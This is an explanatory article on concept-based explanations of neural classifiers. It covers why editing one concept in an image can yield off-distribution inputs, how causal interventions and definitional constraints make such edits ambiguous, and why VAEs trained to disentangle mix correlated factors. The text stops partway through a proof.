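# Entangled Concepts and the Limits of Disentanglement: Why Changing One Concept Can Produce Off-Distribution Inputs

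## What does it mean to change one concept in an input?

Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for finding out which concepts in an input affect a neural network's output. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "grass in the background" or "wears glasses". A researcher changes one concept, leaves the rest of the input alone and records what happens to the output. This sometimes works as a controlled experiment. But concepts in real photographs tend to occur together, as cows do with grass and cars with roads, so an input with one concept changed and the others kept may resemble nothing in the network's training data.

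A classifier is a network that assigns each image a label from a fixed list, and the label it chooses can depend on the background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned this into a thought experiment about a classifier with two labels, "cow" and "camel". If most training pictures of cows show green pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, the network can keep its training error low by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

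### Comparing photographs and editing them

Comparing a classifier's answers on photographs with and without grass does not show whether the grass affects those answers, because the two groups may also contain different proportions of each animal. Suppose a collection has 500 photographs of cows, 450 on grass and 50 on sand, and 500 of camels, 450 on sand and 50 on grass. Classifier A responds only to the animal's shape and never makes a mistake. It outputs "cow" for 90% of the grass photographs and 10% of the sand photographs. This gap of 80 percentage points comes entirely from the cows being mostly on grass and the camels mostly on sand. Classifier B, which responds only to the colour of the ground, also has a large gap, of 100 points.

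Comparing cows only with other cows is better. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs that does this for 45 kinds of animal. One part shows the animals in their usual habitat and the other in an unusual one, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models, which match images with text, do markedly worse on the unusual part. But a photograph of a polar bear on grass may also differ from one on snow in its light, its distance or the animal's pose. The main experiment of Beery and colleagues has the same limitation. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten fixed wildlife cameras, and its error rose from 19% at those locations to 41% at nine new ones with a similar mix of species. New locations differ in vegetation, lighting and often the camera, so the result shows that surroundings matter but not which part of them.

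Editing a photograph can change the background while leaving every pixel of the animal the same. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of pictures from ImageNet, a large labelled photograph collection, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the new background came from a random class than when it came from another picture of the object's own class. Both sets of images were cut and pasted in the same way, so the pasting itself is unlikely to have caused the gap.

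More recent classifiers still show the effect, but its size varies greatly with the object and background. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and compared each result with the same object on flat grey. Averaged over 20 classifiers, accuracy on airplanes fell by 51 points in front of buildings and by 4 in front of clouds. For dogs, no background changed accuracy by much more than 2 points. Li also pasted each object back onto its own photograph, an edit that should change nothing. In one set of images, this shifted the number of correct answers by more than 8 in 800 for 6 of the 20 classifiers tested. Because an edit always changes something besides the concept, a careful experiment has to measure how much those other changes affect the results.

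There is some direct evidence that models' answers about edited images carry over to ordinary ones. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) erased an object from a scene, left the objects that usually appear with it, and asked vision-language models whether the erased object was there. They then subtracted each model's error on a control question, about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image, from its error on the erased object. Across 18 models, this difference had a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often each model reported absent objects in unedited photographs. This is a good reason to take edits seriously, at least for erasing objects from cluttered scenes, where the edited picture is still fairly ordinary.

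### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

The contrast between comparing photographs and editing them has a standard form in the theory of causation. A structural causal model is a list of assignments that states how each variable gets its value. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, wrote down a very simple one for images:

$$(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k) = h(\varepsilon_C), \qquad I = g(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k, \varepsilon_I).$$

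Here $C_0$ to $C_k$ are the concepts, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The function $h$ draws them jointly from a source of randomness $\varepsilon_C$, which lets cows and grass appear together. The function $g$ produces the image $I$ from the concepts and additional noise $\varepsilon_I$, which covers everything the concepts don't specify, such as the exact pose or the film grain. The classifier $f$ receives only the image, so a concept can affect its output $f(I)$ only through the pixels. Variables that generate the data in this way are called factors of variation. In experiments, each factor usually represents one concept, but the factors that generate real photographs may not match the concepts people have words for.

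Let $C_0$ be "grass background". Observation means looking at the images in which $C_0$ happens to equal 1, and the classifier's average output over them is $\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C_0 = 1]$. Intervention means setting $C_0$ to 1 by force. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the operation, one deletes the assignment that normally determines the variable and puts a constant in its place, which cuts every arrow leading into it. The do-operator is the notation for this, and the point of having it is that in general

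$$\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] \neq \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C_0 = 1].$$

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains about the smallest possible example. A hidden coin $U$ lands 1 with probability $p$, and two variables copy it: $X = U$ and $Y = U$. Anyone who observes $X = 1$ can be certain that $Y = 1$. Anyone who forces $X$ to 1 has not touched the coin, and $Y$ equals 1 with probability $p$, as before. The invented photographs behave in the same way. Put all 1,000 animals on grass, and classifier A outputs "cow" for half of them; put them all on sand, and it still outputs "cow" for half. The gap of 80 points has gone. Classifier B goes from 100% to 0%, and its dependence on the background is now plain. (The difference between two such interventional averages is the causal concept effect that gives the paper by Goyal and colleagues its title.)

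An intervention concerns a whole population of images, while a counterfactual concerns a single image. For a photograph of a cow on grass, one counterfactual is the photograph that would have existed had the cow been standing on sand, with the same cow, light and camera angle. To compute it from a structural causal model, one infers which noise values are compatible with the original photograph, changes the assignment for the background, and runs the model forward with those noise values. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) points out that nobody can ever observe a counterfactual. In this example the cow stood on grass, so there is no real photograph to check the edited one against.

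This scheme assumes that a researcher can set one concept while leaving the rest unchanged, and that the researcher has access to $g$. The first assumption may fail when concepts exclude each other, as Goyal and colleagues note. For example, a face cannot gain a full beard and stay clean-shaven. Without $g$, cutting and pasting is a passable way to change an image's background. But testing whether a person's sex affects a classifier that recognises doctors would ideally involve replacing each male doctor with a female one in the same clothes and position, which pasting cannot do. Researchers therefore train a second network to approximate $g$.

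### How a variational autoencoder generates an edited input

Most of this research used the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, called latent variables. Its decoder generates an image from such a list.

The compression is deliberately imprecise. For each latent variable the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$, and the VAE then draws $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise from a standard bell curve. The decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from the drawn values. Training adjusts both halves together so as to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the training images:

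$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi; x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The encoder $q_\phi(z \mid x)$, with adjustable weights $\phi$, assigns a distribution of latent values to the image $x$. The decoder $p_\theta(x \mid z)$, with weights $\theta$, gives the probability of the image given the latent values. The first term, called the reconstruction term, is the average log-probability of getting the original image back, so it rewards accuracy. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), for a decoder with bell-shaped noise, this term is, up to constants, the negative squared difference between the original image and the rebuilt one.

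The second term involves the prior $p(z)$, a distribution over latent values that the designer fixes before training. The usual choice is a standard bell curve for every latent variable, each independent of the others, so that $p(z) = p(z_1)\,p(z_2) \cdots p(z_d)$. Independence here means that the value of one coordinate carries no information about any other. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, equal to zero only when the two coincide. With bell curves throughout it comes to

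$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j} \left( \mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2 \right).$$

A latent variable with mean 0 and spread 1 incurs no penalty, but it carries no information about the image. One with mean 2 and spread 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 2.3, so training favors it only if it improves reconstruction by more than that. Without this penalty, the encoder could place its codes anywhere and leave gaps between them, and the decoder would produce nonsense from points in those gaps. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that the objective $\mathcal{L}$ never exceeds $\log p_\theta(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the generative model, so training raises a lower bound on how well the model accounts for its data.

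You can edit an image with a VAE by encoding it, changing one latent variable and decoding the result. The output is a useful counterfactual only if that latent variable corresponds to the intended concept and nothing else. A representation is disentangled if this holds for every factor. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note that the field has no single accepted formal definition of disentanglement, but they give the intuition that a change in one factor of variation should change one coordinate of the representation. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) make this exact in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They treat the latent variables as a function of the true factors and tabulate how fast each latent variable changes with each factor. The representation is disentangled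 if the table can be reordered so that only its diagonal is non-zero.

A disentangled representation is meant to have a separate variable for each concept. Träuble and colleagues use the example of foot length and body height, which are correlated in any realistic set of pictures of people. In a disentangled representation, one variable would control foot length and another would control height. In an entangled one, a single variable might control both as overall size, and a researcher who changed it could not attribute the change in the classifier's output to either concept. The formula for $\mathcal{L}$ has no term for foot length, height or any other concept.

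### Support and off-distribution inputs

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which a network's training inputs are drawn. Its support is the set of inputs with non-zero probability, and the support of the concepts is the set of concept combinations that can occur. An off-distribution input may be inside the support but very improbable, or it may be outside the support and never occur. In the invented collection, 5% of the photographs show a cow on sand, so that combination is uncommon but inside the support. Concepts can be correlated without any combination being missing. If all 500 cows stood on grass because the process that produced the photographs never put a cow on sand, a cow on sand would be outside the support. We can't tell from a finite collection whether a missing combination is rare or outside the support, since one that appears in none of 1,000 pictures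 might appear once in a million.

An image can also be off-distribution even when its concepts are ordinary. For example, a cow pasted onto a meadow may have a visible outline around it. Cows in meadows are common, but no camera would record that outline.

Disentanglement can produce off-distribution inputs. Träuble and colleagues observe that if each latent variable controlled one concept and the prior drew each variable independently, the decoder would generate every combination of the concepts, including those missing from the training data.

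To measure how one concept affects a network's output, a researcher needs an input in which only that concept has changed. When concepts usually occur together, such an input is rare in the training distribution or outside its support. The network's response may then be due to the unfamiliar combination or to flaws in the edited image, as well as to the concept, and a researcher can't distinguish these causes from the response alone.

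## When are two concepts entangled in the data?

Two concepts are entangled in the data when they do not vary independently. They may be correlated even though every combination of them occurs, some combinations may be missing, one concept may cause the other, or the two may be linked by definition, so that changing one always changes the other. A pair can fit several of these descriptions, and the correlation coefficient does not distinguish between them.

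### Rare combinations and missing combinations

Call the invented collection of 1,000 photographs from the previous section set A: 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. Set B has the same 900 common scenes, but its other 100 photographs all show cows on sand. Assume that the process behind set B never puts a camel on grass. For two yes-or-no concepts, the correlation is

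$$r = \frac{n_{\text{cow,grass}}\; n_{\text{camel,sand}} - n_{\text{cow,sand}}\; n_{\text{camel,grass}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{cow}}\; n_{\text{camel}}\; n_{\text{grass}}\; n_{\text{sand}}}},$$

where each $n$ is a number of photographs. Set A gives $(450 \cdot 450 - 50 \cdot 50)/(500 \cdot 500) = 0.80$, and set B gives $(450 \cdot 450)/(550 \cdot 450) = 0.82$. By this measure the two collections are almost equally entangled.

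Now swap the background of every photograph, so that grass becomes sand and sand becomes grass.

| | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| Set A after the swap | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450 |
| Set B | 450 | 450 | 100 | 0 |
| Set B after the swap | 100 | 0 | 450 | 450 |

In set A, 90% of the edited images show combinations that each make up only 5% of the original data. In set B, 45% of the edited images show a cow on sand, which makes up 10% of the original data, and another 45% show a camel on grass, which never occurs there.

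A classifier that outputs "camel" only when it detects both a camel's shape and sand would mislabel the 50 camels on grass in set A, so training on set A would push it towards a different rule. On set B it would make no mistakes, and neither would a classifier that responds to shape alone, because the two disagree only about camels on grass and set B has none. If a researcher trains a network on set B and then moves a camel onto grass, the output depends on which of these rules the network learned, and the training labels don't determine which one it learns.

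Combinations can be missing from real photographs too. In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2021) drew training sets of 5,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, so that pairs of attributes were strongly correlated. In these samples, only men had moustaches or goatees. Wang and Jordan were testing a method meant to ignore attributes that merely accompany the one it has to predict. When sex was the accompanying attribute, the method was worse than a predictor built on a VAE's latent variables at recognising moustaches (79% against 86%) and goatees (73% against 87%), though it did better on most other pairs. The missing combination may be the reason, but those two pairs were also more strongly correlated in training than the others (about 0.89 against 0.76 to 0.80), and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

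### Height and foot length

Many concepts take a range of values. Suppose that height and foot length, each measured in standard deviations from its average, follow standard bell curves (Gaussians) with a correlation of 0.8. Among people whose foot length is $f$, height then follows a narrower bell curve with

$$\text{mean} = 0.8f, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6.$$

An input could combine a height of $+2$ with a foot length of $-2$. Neither value is unusual by itself, since about one person in 44 is at least that tall and about one in 44 has feet at least that short. But a foot length of $-2$ predicts a height of $-1.6$. A height of $+2$ is 3.6 above that prediction, or six of the narrower curve's standard deviations. Under this model, about 5 people in a trillion would be at least that tall with feet at least that short, so we wouldn't expect to find one among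 everyone alive. Real measurements seldom follow a bell curve so far from the average, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, checking each concept separately would reveal nothing wrong with this input.

Whether an edit produces such an input depends on its size. Someone with a height of $+2$ has a predicted foot length of $+1.6$. Shortening the foot by one standard deviation, to $+0.6$, gives an only mildly unusual combination, since about one in 20 people of that height have feet that short or shorter. Shortening it by 3.6 gives the extreme case above. In general, if two concepts have a correlation of $\rho$, knowing one reduces the standard deviation of the other from 1 to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. An edit of one original standard deviation therefore equals $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of the reduced ones, which is 1.7 for a correlation of 0.8 and 7.1 for a correlation of 0.99. If the correlation is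 strong enough, even a small edit moves the input outside the region where there are data.

### Factorised support and overlap

The difference between sets A and B has a name. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, define the support of $k$ factors as factorised if

$$\mathcal{S}(p(z_1, \dots, z_k)) = \mathcal{S}(p(z_1)) \times \mathcal{S}(p(z_2)) \times \cdots \times \mathcal{S}(p(z_k)).$$

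Here $p(z_1, \dots, z_k)$ is the joint distribution of the factors, $\mathcal{S}$ is its support, and $\times$ forms every combination. The support is factorised when any values that are possible separately are also possible together. Set A has a factorised support. Set B does not, because it has camels and grass but no camel on grass. Independent factors always have a factorised support, but factors with a factorised support can still be dependent, as in set A.

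Height and foot length also have a factorised support in the Gaussian model, because a bell curve never reaches zero. This is a weakness of the condition, which only separates possible combinations from impossible ones and allows possible ones to be arbitrarily rare.

With many concepts, the condition is also hard to check. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, and no dataset of realistic size could contain them all. Roth and colleagues therefore ask only that every pair of factors have a factorised support, which for thirty such concepts means checking 435 pairs with four combinations each. This is a weaker requirement. In a collection of portraits, people might wear any two of a hat, sunglasses and a scarf but never all three. Every pair would pass, and adding a scarf to someone in a hat and sunglasses would still produce a combination that never occurs. (Roth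 and colleagues use the pairwise condition to train disentangled representations.)

Wang and Jordan had arrived at the same condition, which they call independent support, from the theory of causation. They consider concepts that do not affect one another but may share a hidden common cause $C$. They assume that no value of $C$ rules out a value that a concept can otherwise take. Every combination of the concepts' possible values is therefore possible.

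Sets A and B show why the second assumption matters. Let $C$ be the region where a photographer works, and let animal and background be independent within each region.

- To get set A, split the photographs equally between pasture country and desert country. In pasture country, 94.7% of the animals are cows and 94.7% of the backgrounds are grass. In desert country, the same percentages are camels and sand. Both animals and both backgrounds occur in both regions, so all four combinations occur.
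- To get set B, take 45% of the photographs in pasture country, where there are only cows and only grass. Take the rest in desert country, where there is only sand and 82% of the animals are camels. Camels and grass never occur in the same region, so no photograph shows a camel on grass.

The animal has no effect on the background in either version. A combination can therefore be missing because one concept restricts the other, or because a common cause rules it out. As an example of a restriction, Wang and Jordan say that a picture of a rabbit will not have the sea as its background, because rabbits can't swim. Some rabbits do swim, so even this combination may only be rare.

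Statisticians know Wang and Jordan's second assumption as positivity, or the overlap condition. In a medical study, overlap means that among patients of every kind, some receive the drug and some do not. If doctors never prescribe it to people over 80, the records contain no information about what it does to them. For photographs, the background plays the part of the drug and the animal the part of the kind of patient. If the animal is the only thing that distorts the comparison between backgrounds, the effect of forcing every background to be grass is

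$$\mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(\text{grass})] = \sum_{a} P(a)\; \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid \text{grass}, a],$$

where $a$ runs over cow and camel, and $f(I)$ is the classifier's output. Set A supplies 50 photographs for the camel term, which is enough for a rough estimate with about three times the random error of one based on 450. Set B supplies none, and no reweighting of its photographs can make up for that. For two concepts, overlap in this sense and factorised support are the same condition. A picture of a camel on grass made by a generator would let a researcher fill in the missing term, but its content would come from the generator's assumptions and not from any photograph of a camel on grass.

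Whether a support factorises also depends on the choice of concepts. In another of Wang and Jordan's examples, one variable ranges from 1 to 2, another ranges from 0 to 2, and every combination occurs. But if the same data are described by the sum and difference of the two variables, some combinations are missing. A sum of 4 requires both variables to equal 2, so the difference must be 0, while a sum of 1 forces the difference to be 1.

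### When one concept causes the other

Träuble and colleagues point out that height and foot length may be correlated because age and sex affect both. With common causes like these, it is at least clear what changing foot length alone would mean. This is less clear when one concept causes another. For example, ageing turns hair grey, so an editor who makes a dark-haired person older has to decide whether to turn the hair grey too.

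*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), a paper on discrimination, distinguishes two kinds of change. A *ceteris paribus* change alters one attribute and keeps everything else the same, while a *mutatis mutandis* change also alters whatever that attribute causes. Suppose that a classifier's score for "retired" rises by 0.20 when a face looks older and by 0.30 when the hair is grey, and that ageing turns hair grey in 80% of cases. The effect of ageing is then 0.20 if the hair is kept dark, and averages $0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.44$ if the hair is allowed to change. Both figures are correct. The first is the direct effect of the older face, and the second is the total effect of ageing, including its effect through hair colour.

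Making a face look older while keeping its hair dark isolates age, but it is more likely to produce an off-distribution input than also turning the hair grey, because old faces with dark hair are rarer. The direction of causation also matters. Dyeing someone's hair grey does not make them older, so an edit to hair colour should leave the face unchanged even when the goal is to measure the total effect.

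A well-known case from the 1970s has the same structure. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate school. Within departments the gap disappeared, and some departments admitted women at a slightly higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. On the standard causal reading, sex affects admission partly through the choice of department, and comparing applicants to the same department removes that part of the effect.

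### Concepts that depend on each other by definition

The edits so far describe things that could exist, however unlikely, but some edits describe things that cannot. *Causal Models with Constraints*, by Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), uses the example of blood cholesterol. If total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, then nobody can have an LDL of 120, an HDL of 70 and a total of 180, because 120 and 70 make 190. Collecting more data might eventually produce a photo of a camel on grass, but it would never produce a patient with these values. A neural network that takes the three numbers as separate inputs will still return an output for them.

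A standard structural causal model lets a researcher set all its variables at once, so it cannot rule out raising total cholesterol while LDL and HDL keep their old values. Beckers and colleagues add constraints that every outcome must satisfy. With these constraints, that intervention has no solution unless the researcher frees at least one component from its usual causes. If only LDL is free, it rises by the full amount. If both are free, any pair of values with the right sum is a solution, so the intervention is ambiguous.

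In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines show how this ambiguity can reverse a conclusion. In their invented population, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL prevents it. Each is either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. Setting total cholesterol to medium gives a 10% probability of heart disease if HDL is high and LDL is low, but 80% if HDL is low and LDL is high. Their figures imply a rate of 48% in the whole population and 61% among people who already have medium cholesterol. Setting total cholesterol to medium can therefore lower the risk or raise it, and neither result matches the rate a researcher would observe. A randomised trial would produce a single number that depended on how its particular drug worked, and the results wouldn't reveal this dependence. Spirtes and Scheines argue that, without further information,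 the most informative answer is the full range of possible effects.

They also note that the ambiguity would not matter for heart disease if its risk depended only on total cholesterol, because every way of setting the total to medium would then give the same risk. It would still matter for a disease that depended on HDL alone.

Concepts in images can be related in the same way. Crimson is a shade of red, so an object can't stop being red and stay crimson. Hair that is one colour all over can't be both black and blond. Removing "black hair" from a portrait is ambiguous, because the hair has to become some other colour, and a classifier may respond differently to blond and grey.

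An edit can be ambiguous when the list of concepts includes one defined in terms of others. Suppose a person is 180 cm tall with feet 27 cm long, so that foot length is 15% of height. Lengthening the feet to 30 cm could leave the height at 180 cm and raise the proportion to 16.7%, or keep the proportion at 15% and raise the height to 200 cm. The instruction "change foot length and nothing else" doesn't specify which edit to make. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity with a point on a plane. Moving it to a new horizontal position can preserve its vertical position, its direction from the origin or its distance from the origin, but generally only one of the three.

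### Can a person's sex or race change alone?

Total cholesterol is defined by arithmetic, but people disagree about whether sex and race are partly defined by the features that go with them. The causal reading of the Berkeley figures treats sex and choice of department as separate variables. It assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism that one could alter without disturbing the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject this assumption for sex. They argue that many supposed effects of sex, such as the pattern that steers more men than women into mathematics, are part of what being a man or a woman means in a society. They compare the situation to removing one hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion rather than water with one property changed.

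Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's longer analogy is with religion. They accept that an experimenter can easily tell an employer that a candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, and then record the employer's decision. But they deny that the result isolates the effect of being Catholic from the effect of the belief, because the pope's role helps make Catholicism the religion it is, whatever one candidate thinks of him. For the same reason, they argue, holding the department constant at Berkeley does not isolate the effect of sex.

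This argument is strong against a variable for "sex and nothing else" but weaker against experiments. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) discusses a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with stereotypically white or black names. The name affected how often employers called back. The researchers changed a signal of race, not anyone's race, and the result is informative because employers treat the name as a sign of the applicant's race. Weinberger leaves open whether race itself can vary independently of a person's other properties. He also notes that such variables are often a problem because they allow too many possible interventions, as total cholesterol does, and that a researcher has to specify which one is meant.

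There is less distance between the two sides than this suggests. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, which criticises causal studies of race perception, states plainly that tests of discrimination are possible. Its complaint is that they rest on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and that researchers rarely state either. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, keep race as a cause but model it as a high-level summary of the features that constitute it, much as total cholesterol summarises LDL and HDL. Changing race then means changing some of those features, and the model has to state how they correspond to race. (*Backtracking* counterfactuals, which *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applies to social categories, do not assume modularity in the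 first place.)

Weinberger's argument applies well to image classifiers, which receive only pixels and so can respond only to visible signals. To test whether sex affects a classifier that recognises doctors, a researcher has to choose which signals to edit. One edit might alter only the face, while another might also lengthen the hair and add make-up. Both turn a picture of a male doctor into one of a female doctor, but the classifier's score might drop only for the second. Reporting the result as "the effect of sex" would hide that difference, just as "medium cholesterol" hides the difference between a 10% and an 80% risk of heart disease.

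## Why do VAEs built to disentangle mix correlated concepts together?

The standard VAE objective has no term for any concept, so researchers who wanted one latent variable per concept added a penalty on dependence between the latent variables. They assumed that the factors behind the data vary independently, and that a VAE with independent latent variables would therefore find them. If the factors are correlated, latent variables that match them one to one are correlated too, and the penalty then favours a VAE that mixes factors in its latent variables.

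### Three penalties on dependence

β-VAE multiplies the second term of the VAE objective by a number $\beta$ greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

Under the prior $p(z)$ the latent variables are independent, so a larger $\beta$ pushes the encoder's output towards independence. It also has a side effect. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of latent values over the whole training set, which one gets by encoding every image and pooling the results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that the $D_{KL}$ term, averaged over the images, is a sum of three parts:

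$$I(x; z) \;+\; D_{KL}\Big(q(z) \,\Big\|\, \prod_j q(z_j)\Big) \;+\; \sum_j D_{KL}\big(q(z_j) \,\|\, p(z_j)\big).$$

The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much the latent variables reveal about the image. The middle term, slightly misleadingly called "total correlation", measures how strongly the latent variables depend on one another, and it is zero only if they are independent. The last term measures how far each latent variable's distribution is from its Gaussian prior. β-VAE penalizes all three more heavily than a standard VAE does, so its latent variables carry less information about the image and its reconstructions get worse.

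Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, avoided this side effect with FactorVAE. It keeps the original objective $\mathcal{L}$ and subtracts only a multiple of the total correlation:

$$\mathcal{L} - \gamma\, D_{KL}\Big(q(z) \,\Big\|\, \prod_j q(z_j)\Big).$$

Computing the total correlation exactly requires a pass through the whole dataset each time. Kim and Mnih instead train a second network to distinguish genuine lists of latent values from shuffled ones, in which each value comes from a different image. If the latent variables are independent, shuffling doesn't change their distribution, and the second network can do no better than chance. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues multiplies the total correlation by $\beta$ and leaves the other two parts unchanged. This objective equals FactorVAE's when $\beta = 1 + \gamma$, but Chen and colleagues estimate the penalty directly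 from batches of images.

Kim and Mnih acknowledged that their definition of disentanglement does not allow for correlated factors and suits synthetic data better than most realistic data. Chen and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained β-TCVAE on computer-generated faces that differed only in two pose factors, which were correlated in one version of the data, and reported "no problem" in finding the correct factors. But a disentangled result was less likely when some poses were over-represented, even though the most common pose was only four times as common as the rarest. By comparison, in set A, the invented collection of cows and camels, a cow on grass is nine times as common as a cow on sand.

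### Independence does not identify the factors

The penalties have a problem even when the true factors are independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence can't single out the disentangled solution. Take two or more latent variables with any continuous distribution $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Their theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. The proof constructs them:

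1. Replace each latent variable by its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. The results are independent and uniform.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that has this percentile on a standard bell curve. The results are independent standard bell curves.
3. Rotate. The joint density of independent standard bell curves depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. With a suitable angle, each new coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones.
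4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, one coordinate at a time, to return to the original distribution.

Suppose an object's size and brightness are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the rotation is by 45 degrees. An object with size 0.9 and brightness 0.5 becomes the point (1.28, 0) after step 2, (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation and (0.82, 0.82) at the end. Changing only its size, from 0.9 to 0.1, moves the end point to (0.18, 0.18), so both new coordinates change by the same amount.

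Now take a perfectly disentangled VAE and put the inverse of $f$ in front of its decoder. The new model has the same prior as the old one and generates the same images with the same probabilities, but each of its latent variables changes both size and brightness. Training uses only the images, so nothing in the data favours one model over the other. (The theorem covers only independent priors, though Locatello and colleagues expect that a similar result holds for others.)

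They note that disentanglement can still be possible in practice, but something other than the fit to the data has to select the disentangled model, such as the network's design or the structure of the particular dataset. Their experiments suggest that this selection is unreliable. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets whose true factors were known. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They also found that the penalties usually removed correlations between the latent values that the encoder samples, but often not between the encoder's means, which researchers normally use as the representation.

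Still, VAEs do better than the theorem alone would suggest, probably because a standard encoder adds noise to each latent variable separately. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, argue that this favours decoders in which different latent variables change the image in perpendicular directions. The result resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most.

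*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) tested this explanation by giving a β-VAE's encoder a more flexible kind of noise and leaving the rest of the model, including the pressure towards independence, unchanged. Disentanglement got much worse. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn objects in a coloured room, the average DCI score (a common measure on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.53 to 0.18. So the penalties that researchers designed for disentangling are not enough by themselves, and the encoder's simple noise also contributes.

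This selection works only if the perpendicular directions happen to match the factors. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) gives a strong version of the conclusion from this line of work, that the principal directions of the training data dictate what a VAE disentangles. When two factors are correlated, one of those directions tends to follow the correlation, so moving along it changes both factors together.

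### Why a disentangled model cannot match correlated data

With independent factors, a disentangled model and its mixed versions fit the data equally well. With correlated factors, the disentangled model fits worse. Träuble and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1. Let $c$ be the true factors and $p^*(c)$ their joint distribution, which is not a product of separate distributions because the factors are correlated. Let the prior be such a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Assume that some smooth function $f^*$ with a smooth inverse turns the factors into latent variables that follow the prior exactly. Then a model can match the true distribution of images, $p_\theta(x) = p^*(x)$, if and only if its latent variables are entangled. The proof has five steps:

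1. Describe the model by its function $f_\theta$ from factors to latent variables, and assume that it is otherwise perfect, so that it draws the right images for any given factors. Drawing latent values from the prior and applying $f_\theta$ backwards gives the model's own distribution of factors,
$$p_\theta(c) = p\big(f_\theta(c)\big)\,\big|\det \nabla f_\theta(c)\big|.$$
2. The average log-probability that the model assigns to real images is a constant minus $D_{KL}(p^*(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x))$. It is highest when this divergence is zero.
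3. The divergence between the two distributions of images equals the divergence between the two distributions of factors, $D_{KL}(p^*(c) \,\|\, p_\theta(c))$.
4. In a disentangled model each latent variable depends on one factor. The latent variables are independent under the prior, so $p_\theta(c)$ is a product of separate distributions and the model generates every combination of the factors' values. But $p^*(c)$ is not a product, so the divergence is greater than zero.
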